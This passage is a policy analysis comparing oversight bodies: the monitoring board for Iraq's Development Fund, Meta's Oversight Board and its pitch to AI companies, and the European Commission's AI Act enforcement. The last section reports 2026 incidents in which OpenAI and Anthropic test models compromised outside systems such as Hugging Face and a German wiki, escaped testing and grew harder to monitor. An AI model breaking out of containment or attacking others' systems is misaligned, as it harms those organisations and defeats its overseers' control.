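| KPMG presents its audit of January–June 2004 | 12 October 2004 | 90 |

The first audit arrived 419 days after the resolution. Negotiating the terms with the CPA took more than a third of that time. Choosing an auditor took almost another four months, mostly because the two sides had to agree on the scope of the work and the CPA then had to invite bids. The board vetoed the CPA's first nominee because of information that the CPA's selection committee had not had, and approved KPMG a week later. This is the clearest case of the board changing what the CPA did, and it concerned the one decision that the CPA could not carry out without the board.

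By the end of June 2004, the Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA) had spent or committed more than $19 billion of the roughly $23 billion in Iraqi money under its control. These figures come from the House Committee on Government Reform's *The Development Fund for Iraq* (2005), the record of the first congressional hearing on the fund. Nearly $12 billion had left New York as cash, more than $5 billion of it in the CPA's last six weeks. One $2.4 billion shipment was the largest in the Federal Reserve's history.

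Joseph Benkert, a Pentagon official who attended the board's meetings as an observer, gave Congress some reasons for the rush. Large transfers from the Oil-for-Food programme had reached the fund that spring, the CPA would lose control of the money when it dissolved, and the interim Iraqi government would have limited power to sign contracts. KPMG did not report on the period of heaviest spending until October, more than three months after the CPA dissolved.

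### What the auditors found

KPMG concluded that the proceeds of all known oil sales, except barter deals, had reached the fund, and that officials had properly authorised and recorded the payments out of it. But nobody knew how much oil Iraq had produced, because its oilfields lacked working meters, and the CPA believed smugglers had taken an unknown amount. The board judged that the controls were too weak to give reasonable assurance that the export figures were complete or that the money had gone where it should.

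The second audit covered individual contracts in more detail. *International Auditors Find Serious Problems with Bush Administration’s Management of Iraqi Funds* (2004), by the House Committee on Government Reform minority staff, quotes the audit on 37 cases, worth $185 million, in which nobody could find the contract file. A CPA adviser to the oil ministry had authorised a $2.6 million payment for which the auditors could find no contract, no bidding and no evidence of work. In another case, the CPA signed a contract over the objections of the Iraqi representative on its spending committee, paid $2.9 million in advance and later cancelled the contract.

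The board had the right to see every record, but its auditors could not get into every office. The Iraqi government did not approve their visits to ministries until August 2004, and security problems kept them out of two. The Kurdish regional government refused to open its accounts. The CPA had sent it $1.4 billion six days before dissolving, and KPMG could not verify the regional government's statement that the money was still unspent.

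### The contracts awarded without competition

In March 2004 the board noticed that the CPA had used Iraqi money to pay Kellogg, Brown and Root (KBR) under a contract that no other company had been able to bid on. KBR was a subsidiary of Halliburton, Vice President Dick Cheney's former employer. The US Army Corps of Engineers managed the contract, under which KBR repaired oil facilities and imported fuel.

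*Disorder, Negligence and Mismanagement* (2004), by Revenue Watch, a project that monitored Iraq's oil income, suggests that the Pentagon switched the contract to Iraqi money because Congress had begun to require competitive bidding for American reconstruction money. The timing makes this unlikely to be the full explanation. A Corps officer testified that he and his colleagues learned around April or May 2003 that Iraqi money would help pay for the work, but Congress did not pass the appropriation until that November.

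The Pentagon's auditors, the Defense Contract Audit Agency, were already examining KBR's costs. In April 2004 the board asked the CPA for the auditors' reports. Bremer replied that his staff were trying to obtain them. The board kept asking, and in October it received copies with much of the content blacked out. KBR had chosen the 463 deletions, and the Pentagon had accepted every one. Christopher Shays, the Republican who chaired the hearing, said the deletions hid almost every meaningful number.

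Part of the delay was innocent, because the Pentagon's auditors did not finish their reports on the Iraqi-funded work until between August and October 2004. The deletions are harder to defend. The Corps said its lawyers had warned that publishing KBR's commercial information without the company's consent might be a crime under the Trade Secrets Act. Yet the head of the audit agency had announced $61 million in suspected overcharges at a press conference in December 2003 and had not been prosecuted. Several legal experts told members of Congress that overcharges were not trade secrets. Shays complained that the Pentagon had treated the UN like a private citizen asking for government papers, although the Security Council had authorised the spending.

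Meanwhile, in June 2004, the board had decided to have its own special audit, but it depended on others to arrange one. The CPA dissolved before it had hired anyone, and the Iraqi government then took over the task. In October the United States offered to commission the audit, but it did not sign a contract with the auditor, KPMG, until April 2005. KPMG then withdrew from the KBR part because of a conflict of interest. The American government gave that part to an American official, the Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction, and told the board very late.

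The board discussed the results on 4 and 5 October 2005, about 18 months after it had first raised the subject. Its statement, which appears in Global Trade Review's *Iraq Development Fund sets record straight*, covers 24 contracts of more than $5 million each that were awarded without competition. They totaled $1.963 billion, of which KBR's contract made up $1.367 billion, or 70%. In some of the other 23, KPMG found too little justification for avoiding competition, missing proof of delivery, or billing errors.

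The Pentagon's auditors had questioned $208 million of KBR's costs, meaning that they did not think the company had justified them. A contracting officer then decides whether the government should pay questioned costs. In June 2005, when the total was $205.2 million, $139 million of it was for fuel and transport from a Kuwaiti supplier. The auditors had compared KBR's prices with those that a Pentagon agency had negotiated. Another $32 million was questioned because KBR had retroactively adjusted fixed prices for Turkish fuel.

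### Whether the money came back

The board recommended that the United States settle the matter with Iraq and quickly reimburse any payments that it could not show to be fair. *Monitoring Board for Iraq finds transportation costs by contractor 'very high'* (UN News, November 2006) reported that another accounting firm, Crowe Chizek, thought the settlements between KBR and the Corps were reasonable. The board still questioned KBR's transport costs, which in some cases made up 86% of the total. The announcement did not mention any refund to the Iraqi fund.

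The board had little more success in changing the CPA's practices. It asked for oil meters in March 2004. The CPA set money aside but had not signed a contract by June, citing security and technical problems. The lack of meters was still among the board's main concerns when it briefed journalists in late 2005, according to UN News' *US should 'seek resolution' with Iraq over Kellogg, Brown and Root contract*. The board also asked for an end to barter deals, in which Iraq exchanged oil for electricity and other goods. These deals bypassed the fund, so Iraq did not pay the 5% of their value that it owed to a UN compensation fund. The board put the missing payments at $16.5 million, which implies about $330 million of barter, almost two-thirds of it in 2004.

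The CPA said it had generally stopped awarding contracts without competition in January 2004, two months before the board raised the issue, so the change is weak evidence of the board's influence. The Iraqi government that followed was more responsive. It ordered ministries to admit the auditors and set up a committee to act on their recommendations.

### The wartime defence

CPA officials and the Pentagon argued that normal accounting was impossible in a war. Stuart Bowen, the special inspector general, accepted part of this, though his reports were severe. Iraq had an insurgency and a cash economy, and its finance ministry had no budget or personnel records when the Americans arrived. CPA staff worked seven days a week and left after short tours, often without telling their replacements where the contract files were. Benkert pointed out that the money had paid hundreds of thousands of government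 employees and kept the ministries running.

Dennis Kucinich, the senior Democrat at the hearing, called the argument a self-serving excuse that Congress would never accept from an international agency. Wartime conditions do help explain the missing meters, the ministries that auditors could not visit and some of the lost paperwork, but not why the CPA ignored its own rule that it must hire a certified public accounting firm. It hired Northstar, which was not such a firm, and used Northstar's staff to help keep the books instead of checking them. The war also had nothing to do with the 463 deletions, which a contractor and lawyers who had the complete reports made.

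### What American investigators could do with the audits

Bowen's office reached similar conclusions to KPMG's but could do more about them. In January 2005 he reported that the CPA had not adequately controlled $8.8 billion that it gave to Iraqi ministries. His staff could verify only 602 of the roughly 8,000 guards on one ministry's payroll. He told the House Committee on Government Reform that there was no assurance about how the ministries had used the money, but that this did not mean anyone had lost or stolen it.

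Bowen's auditors had worked in a Baghdad palace, in the office next to the CPA comptroller's. When they found that too many people had access to a safe full of cash, the comptroller changed the procedure. Bowen also had criminal investigators. In the south-central region, his staff found that $7 million had disappeared and another $89 million lacked proper receipts, and he took three cases to federal prosecutors. The Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction's *Management of Rapid Regional Response Program Contracts in South-Central Iraq* (2006) recommends recovering $571,823 in overpayments on 11 contracts there. The sum is small, but the board never had such a specific figure or anyone to pursue one.

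Congress had even stronger powers but was slow to use them. It held its first hearing on the fund almost a year after the CPA dissolved, by which time its committees had held more than a dozen hearings on the UN's management of Oil-for-Food. It did obtain Federal Reserve records by subpoena, and in March 2005 it obtained the unedited KBR audits. Henry Waxman, a senior Democrat, put the audits on the internet before the Pentagon gave the board full copies. The board therefore got more information about KBR's costs from American investigators than it gave them.

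The board's audits gave Americans new information about the fund as a whole. Waxman's staff, the minority staff of the House Committee on Government Reform, published extracts from the second KPMG audit within weeks. Their *Mismanagement of the Development Fund for Iraq* (2005) summarized another set of audits the day after the board released it on 23 May 2005. Revenue Watch's *Audit Finds More Irregularities and Mismanagement of Iraq's Revenues* (2004) also drew on the board's audits. The board's unanswered requests became a shared grievance for both parties in Congress, and Shays and Waxman wrote jointly to the Pentagon to ask who had approved the deletions. The edited copies existed only because the board had demanded the reports.

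The Pentagon also used the audits. Benkert cited the board's finding that officials had properly authorised and recorded every payment from the fund, and he called KPMG's work very extensive. By the day of the hearing, the Pentagon had not given Shays and Waxman any documents about the deletions.

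## Meta's Oversight Board

Governments backed the five overseers described so far. Meta's Oversight Board has members from many countries, but no state takes part in it. Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, created and funds the board, which reviews the company's decisions about which posts to allow.

Meta, then called Facebook, announced the board in 2018. According to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the board's report on its first five years, the company was facing anger over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which outsiders obtained users' personal details without consent, and over hate speech on Facebook during the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar. Kate Klonick, a law professor who followed the board's creation from inside the company, said in a podcast discussion that she thinks its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had very little to lose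 (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?*, 2026).

### What Meta promised

Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals process can take a case to the board, and Meta can refer cases too. The board selects a few and examines whether Meta followed its own rules and whether those rules respect international human rights law. Meta has promised to obey every ruling on whether a post stays up, unless obeying could break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies. Meta must reply publicly within 60 days, but it can reject the recommendations.

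A case about the Cambodian prime minister, Hun Sen, involved both powers. In 2023 the board ordered Meta to remove a video in which he threatened his opponents. Kenji Yoshino, a board member and law professor, recalled on the podcast that members feared Cambodia would expel Facebook or shut down the internet. Meta still removed the video, but it refused the board's recommendation to suspend Hun Sen's accounts for at least six months.

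Even the board's binding rulings take effect only if Meta chooses to follow them. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, an article in a Harvard law journal, points out that the rulings "technically bind no one" and that the board "exists at the whim of its creator". Yoshino said Meta had never broken its promise to obey the rulings.

### Who chooses the members and who pays

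Facebook chose the first co-chairs, then chose the other original members with them. The board now selects its own candidates, and the trustees who hold its money appoint them for fixed terms. The board had 20 members in July 2026 (Oversight Board, 2026). According to Meta's *Oversight Board Facts*, Meta cannot dismiss members, and its current and former employees cannot serve.

Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take money back after a ruling it dislikes, but it can decide how much to give next time. Meta (2022) committed $150 million over three years, or $50 million a year. In 2024 it committed at least $30 million a year for the next three years, according to CNA's *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028*. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* reports that Meta considered abandoning the board before adding $13 million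 in May 2026 to keep it running through 2028. The trust therefore protects members from punishment for a single ruling, but the board's survival still depends on Meta.

### How much of the advice Meta took

The board received 558,235 cases in 2024 and issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 cases, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Thirty-one of these were summary decisions, which the board issues when Meta reverses its original decision after learning that the board has selected the case. Selection alone therefore often led Meta to correct a mistake. By July 2026 the board had issued more than 200 decisions.

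Yoshino thinks its recommendations have had more effect than its rulings, because many of the disputed posts were obvious errors that Meta would have corrected if anyone had looked at them properly. The annual report classifies the recommendations as they stood in August 2025:

| Status | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 | 15% |
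| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done this or already does it, but has not published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined | 46 | 15% |
| Meta omitted or reframed the recommendation | 26 | 8% |

These categories add up to 315, two fewer than the report's total of 317. The board's five-year report says Meta has implemented 75% of its recommendations, but published evidence shows full or partial implementation of only 107, or about a third. Reaching 75% requires counting unfinished work and changes for which Meta has published no proof. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* gives a higher figure, 80% of the 326 recommendations Meta had answered by the end of 2025, but this includes those it had only agreed to explore.

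A committee of board members measures implementation using public information and internal Meta data, according to the Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations*. Meta relies mainly on its internal data. Outside researchers can count what Meta has published, which supports an implementation rate nearer a third than three-quarters, but they cannot check the rest without the company's help. Some of the evidence goes only to the board, which said it would accept internal Meta documents as proof for one recommendation about what moderators see on their screens.

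When Meta implements a recommendation, that does not always show that the board influenced it either. Until 2024 Meta removed most posts that applied the Arabic word *shaheed*, or "martyr", to people it had listed as dangerous. It then followed the board's advice to relax the rule, and the board's data team later found that, among posts with over 50,000 views, the daily number containing the word had risen by 19.5%. However, the war in Lebanon escalated between the two periods compared, so news of the war may explain part of the rise. The rule change is better evidence of the board's influence, although Meta had asked for the board's opinion and so may already have been considering a change.

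### Donald Trump's suspension

Facebook suspended President Donald Trump indefinitely on 7 January 2021, the day after his supporters stormed the US Capitol, and referred the case to the board. On 5 May the board agreed that he had broken Facebook's rules by praising the rioters, but objected to the indefinite suspension because the rules did not provide for one. It gave Facebook six months to choose a penalty that the rules allowed.

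Facebook answered the Board within a month, though the Columbia Journalism Review noted at the time that some people who knew Zuckerberg expected him to delay as long as he could. Facebook published a scale of penalties for public figures during unrest and suspended Trump for two years, counting from January 2021. The company restored his accounts in early 2023.

The board thus influenced the form of the penalty, while Facebook chose its length. Facebook also declined to answer seven of the board's 46 questions, including some about how the design of the news feed had affected the visibility of Trump's posts. Without those answers, the board lacked the evidence to judge Facebook's part in spreading the posts, though it could still judge what Trump had written.

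### Special treatment for prominent users

Facebook also told the board too little about cross-check, a programme that gave posts by prominent users extra review before moderators could remove them. When the board asked about it during the Trump case, Facebook said it applied to a small number of decisions. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported from leaked documents that the programme had covered 5.8 million users in 2020. A month later the board said publicly that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming. Facebook conceded that its answer could seem misleading and asked the board for advice on the programme.

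Like the board that monitored Iraqi oil money, the Oversight Board learned important facts from people with better sources. Publicity then gave it a chance to push for changes. In December 2022 it made 32 recommendations. The following March, Meta agreed to publish regular reports on cross-check and to change the criteria for adding people to it, as Roth reported for *The Verge*. But Meta kept the programme and refused to publicly mark the accounts it protected.

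### The change of policy in January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and relax its rules on hate speech, including protections for immigrants and LGBTQ people. Meta would also stop removing many kinds of rule-breaking posts unless users reported them. Zuckerberg said that earlier moderation had led to "too much censorship".

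Meta did not consult the board, although it had sometimes sought the board's advice on major policy changes, according to Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*. A coalition of civil society groups urged the board's members to resign in protest. The members stayed and dealt with the new policy through cases already before them.

In April 2025 the board upheld Meta's decisions to allow posts about transgender people's access to bathrooms, ordered the company to remove posts containing racist slurs, and made 17 recommendations. The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree* quotes the board's complaint that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure".

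The rulings determined what happened to a few posts but did not change the policy. The board had asked Meta to examine how its new hate speech rules might harm LGBTQ people, and to remove the word "transgenderism" from the rules. In June 2025 Meta replied that it would assess whether these steps were feasible. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a list updated almost a year later, still contained the same answer to both requests.

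Later in 2025 Meta did ask the board for advice on community notes, the user comments that had replaced fact-checkers in the United States. But *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) explains that Meta asked which factors to consider when introducing the notes in other countries. The board could help Meta apply the new approach abroad, but it had played no part in the decision to adopt it.

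Stone's theory fits this episode fairly well. Meta created the board when it needed to look accountable, and approval from independent experts was the main thing the board could offer or withhold. Many observers thought that by January 2025 the company cared more about pleasing conservatives and the incoming Trump administration. The board could not provide those groups' approval, and Meta could change its policy without the board's consent.

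### The case for copying the board in AI

In July 2026, Yoshino and his fellow board member Ronaldo Lemos argued in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that frontier developers should set up similar bodies. They accept that AI needs legislation but think lawmakers will always lag behind the technology. They want overseers from many regions, with secure funding and fixed terms, who can make some binding decisions. These overseers would apply standards that the company could not change for convenience, and would publish their reasons. The company would have to respond publicly to their advice even when it was free to refuse it.

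Yoshino and Lemos compare this with the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic, whose appointees hold a majority on the company's board of directors. They call the trust innovative but object that its governing agreement is secret, that trustees serve only one year and that shareholders can override them.

Formally, though, the trust has more power than the Oversight Board. Directors can dismiss a chief executive or stop a release, while the Board's rulings on Facebook posts cannot. Klonick questioned how much such powers matter in practice. When OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, employees revolted, he returned and most of the directors left. Like some of the workers in Marino and colleagues' model, Altman was too costly to replace.

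Kevin Frazier, the law professor who hosted the podcast, raised the more basic objection that few outsiders have the expertise, time and resources to decide whether a company should build an AI agent that might replace 10,000 workers in a few days. That is much harder than deciding whether a post urging transgender people to kill themselves breaks the rules, which is an easy question.

The person who complains about a post can usually see it, and Meta can restore or remove it at little expense. A decision to train an AI model, however, happens inside the company, so users cannot appeal against it, and delaying a release may cost a great deal of money and help competitors. Choosing one case in 8,600 may be good enough when each mistake is small and the ruling can guide later decisions, but it is a poor way to catch a single dangerous release, particularly when rulings can take months.

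Yoshino and Lemos reply that the technical questions differ but the problem of restraining private power is the same. The board's record supports them on matters that resemble moderation, such as whether a chatbot should have refused a request or a company should have closed an account, but offers little support on training and release. The closest equivalent at Meta was its January 2025 policy change, which affected the whole system at once, and the company made it without asking the board.

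Critics also worry that a private board makes a company look accountable and so delays regulation. Yoshino said he had seen no sign of this and pointed out that the European Union had gone ahead with its law on online platforms.

### Whether AI companies have followed

The board wants to work on AI. In autumn 2025 it began talks with Meta about changing its governing documents so that it could work with other companies. An unnamed source told Engadget that some AI companies had privately signalled that they were open to working with the board. By April 2026 Meta had not agreed to the change. Meta competes with those AI companies, and board members have received confidential briefings about its systems.

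So far, the board has tried to influence AI developers by publishing. In July 2026 it released a study suggesting that leading AI models might restrict free expression, as Bell (2026) reported in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*. On 1 October it addressed AI builders in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (Oversight Board, 2026).

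Earlier attempts to recruit other social media companies failed. Yoshino said the companies saw the board as under Meta's control and did not want to give a competitor credit. They could also read its published opinions for free. Klonick said several platforms had considered boards of their own but did not think their reputations were bad enough to need one. Yoshino expects that AI companies will act only after a crisis.

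The nearest parallel so far is the White House accord of September 2026, in which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to create independent committees within or alongside their boards of directors, according to Report.az's *AI firms to establish independent committees for safety oversight* (2026). The committees will supervise auditors and safety teams, including the monitoring of models during training, so they may get closer to the important decisions than the Oversight Board did at Meta. But each company will set up its own committee, and according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), the accord is voluntary and has no formal means of enforcement.

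## The European Commission's powers over American AI developers

The European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), can fine OpenAI or Anthropic whether or not they accept its supervision, unlike Meta's Oversight Board, which has only the powers that Meta gave it. The Commission's authority comes from the AI Act, an EU law that applies to any company offering AI models in the EU, wherever it is based. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. By 6 December it had questioned both companies about models that broke into other organisations' systems, but it had not opened a formal investigation or fined anyone.

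### What the Act requires

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data. The Act adds duties for models that pose *systemic risk*, meaning the most capable ones. It presumes that a model is one of these if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations.

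Providers of these models must test them, partly by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and cyberattack. Releasing a model openly does not remove these duties (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). The rules began to apply in August 2025, with a transition period for models already on sale.

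In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts, that turns these duties into more specific steps. Companies can sign it to show how they will comply, but the law also binds those that do not. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

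The Act does not require a developer to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model. This favours the developer, which can keep selling the model while the Commission investigates.

### What the Commission can do

The Commission supervises these models through its AI Office. The office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). If these fail, the Commission can formally demand information. A company that does not answer may receive a second demand and then a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and tell a company to correct a problem.

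Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can keep a model out of Europe. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish firm William Fry, told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that it cannot, and that it can do no more than impose fines. The certification company Nemko lists restricting a model's availability among the AI Office's powers. Article 93 of the AI Act supports Nemko by giving the Commission formal authority to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But Scannell has a point about effective control, because the provider has to carry out the withdrawal and the Commission's main remedy if the provider refuses is a fine.

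The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can fine companies that break the main rules, give it incomplete information or refuse a corrective measure.

### The first test

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models being tested had compromised outside organisations' systems. Both companies told the Commission before telling the public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The Commission's enforcement powers took effect a few days later.

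The Commission first used these powers in the last week of August. It asked developers of the most advanced models how they prevented model theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored models after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the recipients.

By mid-October, press reports had identified OpenAI and Anthropic among them. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the two companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the inquiries an investigation, although the Commission had not begun formal proceedings.

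On 6 November, 108 days after OpenAI's disclosure, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies did not always know what their AI agents were doing. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

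The French technology site KultureGeek reports that the Commission received the replies on 24 November. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or possibly in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. This was still its position two days later, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

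There is little evidence so far that the Commission has changed how either company tests its models. OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI halted development and testing of its advanced models for two weeks and tightened its security. But that page dates from 19 August, about a week before the Commission's first formal requests, and it links the pause to the incident. OpenAI may also have had the new European powers in mind.

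The powers have had a clearer effect on what information the Commission can get from developers. In May 2026 the EU still depended on developers to volunteer access to their models (The Decoder, *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*). OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new cybersecurity model. Anthropic turned down a meeting with European lawmakers and the EU's cybersecurity agency about the risks of its Mythos model, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson responded that once the EU's powers took effect in August, it would ensure it got access to Mythos if needed (IAPP). By the autumn the Commission could reject the documents developers had volunteered as inadequate and demand better ones.

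The Commission still relies heavily on companies to notice and report problems. Outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German website in the spring, and OpenAI confirmed this in September. OpenAI later filed an incident report, but the Commission would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether OpenAI reported without undue delay. The code's deadlines are also hard to apply, because the agents stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable harm.

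### Whether the Act covers a model under test

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters, of the think tank cep, argues that the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules, because OpenAI was internally evaluating an unreleased model and Article 55's duty to report incidents applies to providers of models on the market. He thinks the gap is built into the law, because developers run their most demanding tests before release. He also thinks aviation handles this better, because independent accident investigators cover test flights too.

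However, at least one of the OpenAI models involved was already on sale in Europe. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, identified it as GPT-5.6 Sol and argued that OpenAI therefore had duties to secure it and report serious incidents. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible was an internal one it never released, so this argument may cover only a small part of what happened.

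Article 55 may offer the Commission a broader case. It requires providers to assess and reduce risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The word "development" would have little meaning in Article 55 if the exemption covered everything before release. A company could answer that the article covers dangers that development leaves in a finished product, such as a hidden flaw, but not laboratory accidents.

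The Commission has also told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. The Act's preamble gives this some support. It treats a developer's own model as not placed on the market when the developer uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that depends on an unreleased model to build its products might not meet those conditions.

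A Commission official quoted by the Italian site Punto Informatico offered a simpler test. The Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but they would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face, the model-hosting platform that OpenAI's models attacked. This division of responsibility is sensible, but Article 2(8) is not worded that way. It excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but the Act defines this as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not describe an escape very well.

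The official's test also requires evidence of an effect in Europe. In November the Commission was still asking the companies which incidents had affected the EU, so it may not yet have had enough evidence to apply the test to every incident.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the Commission's plan to judge each incident separately did not provide legal certainty. He said the EU would have to update the law if the exemption covered a model that broke out of testing. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI, argued that an experimental agent operating in the real world could not be in a "regulatory black hole".

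The companies can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which would then have to decide how far the exemption goes. If Stone is right that courts resist informal influence, American pressure might matter less at that stage. It could still affect whether the Commission brings a case.

### How long enforcement takes

The Commission has not completed a case against a general-purpose model, but European regulators have used other laws against large technology companies. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. In March 2024 the Commission opened investigations of Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms treat other businesses and users.

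| Case | Opened | Fine | Change to the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and OpenAI | March 2023 | €15 million, December 2024 | Privacy notices, a way to object to use of data in training, and age checks, by the end of April 2023 |
| Commission and Apple | March 2024 | €500 million, April 2025 | New terms for apps that direct customers to outside offers, June 2025 |
| Commission and Meta | March 2024 | €200 million, April 2025 | An option with less personalised advertising, November 2024, and a further choice from January 2026 |

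The Italian authority obtained changes in about four weeks because ChatGPT was unavailable in the meantime. It fined OpenAI about 20 months later, and OpenAI said it would appeal. The Commission took 13 months to fine Apple and Meta, which kept operating throughout. More than 20 months passed before Meta offered the last of its changes.

If the Commission opened a formal investigation in January 2027 and took as long as it did with Apple and Meta, it would finish in February 2028. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so the models that caused the incidents would probably be obsolete by then. The Commission could still require better security and testing for later models, but it would have to know enough about them to identify what was missing.

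Italy's success may also be hard to repeat. Its authority asked for notices, forms and age checks, which OpenAI could add without altering the model. Better containment during testing might slow research and affect every model the company develops. Such a change is also harder for a regulator to confirm, because it happens inside the company.

### How much a fine would hurt

The largest possible fine looks small compared with what a frontier developer spends. The Act bases the limit on turnover in the previous financial year. Press reports put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at about $13.1 billion, so a 3% fine would be $393 million. The same reports said the company spent about $8 billion more cash than it took in, which suggests total spending of roughly $21 billion, or $58 million a day. The maximum fine would therefore have equalled about a week's spending.

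The maximum fine in 2027 would depend on revenue in 2026, rising by $300 million for every additional $10 billion. But a fast-growing developer could still prefer to pay the fine rather than delay an important model. The Commission could also fine a company less than the maximum, particularly in a first case that depends on a disputed exemption.

A public finding that a developer had failed to control its models could also worry business customers and help people suing the company. It would give other governments evidence to use. These effects are hard to estimate, and they depend on the Commission establishing facts that the company has not already disclosed.

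### What access to the European market is worth

Losing European customers for a year would probably cost a developer more than the largest fine. The EU produces roughly a sixth of the world's economic output. If OpenAI had earned the same share of its 2025 revenue there, its European sales would have been about $2.2 billion, or more than five times the maximum fine. The true share may be quite different, but a year's lost sales would exceed the fine as long as Europe supplied over 3% of revenue. The company would lose less in profit than in sales, because it would no longer pay to serve those customers.

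A ban would work better against sales to businesses than against individual use. Scannell doubts that a restriction would matter if people could still access the model online. But large European companies need contracts and would risk legal trouble if they evaded a ban, so the developer would probably lose most of their business.

Developers can also withhold products before a regulator blocks them. Meta released its social network Threads in the EU about five months after its American launch in 2023, and Apple delayed its AI features on European iPhones by a similar period in 2024–25. Both companies blamed European regulation. These cases suggest that companies value their European customers enough to release products there eventually, but will delay them if the rules are inconvenient.

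Waiting for access may be more serious with frontier AI, because a new model can find software weaknesses that European companies and governments need to fix. The EU was worried about Mythos partly for this reason. American restrictions on sharing models abroad can also leave Europe without access, even when the developer wants to sell.

*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that Europe depends on American companies for much of its software and is a distant third in AI behind the United States and China. Europeans could turn to Mistral or to Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, but they could not quickly replace the business services that American companies have built around their models. The Commission's leverage is greatest against a single model from a single company, because customers could switch to a competitor. It would be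 weaker if several American developers withdrew together, or if one developer moved so far ahead that the alternatives were much worse.

Virkkunen has said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A market ban can protect European customers from an unsafe product, but the developer could still use the model in its own laboratories, where the summer's incidents began. The ban would therefore protect those customers less against a model that escapes from an American test.

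### Whether the AI Office can check the answers

Agence Europe reported before August that about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Commission then announced another 38 people to monitor AI companies. It can also call on the EU's cybersecurity agency and a scientific panel of 60 experts, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI.

This staff is large compared with those of the Far Eastern Commission or the board that monitored Iraqi oil money. But the AI Office must supervise dozens of developers and assess the kind of tests that even the companies have trouble designing. More staff would help it ask better questions and recognise weak answers, though the office would still have to use its powers to demand the internal records that show what a model did during testing.

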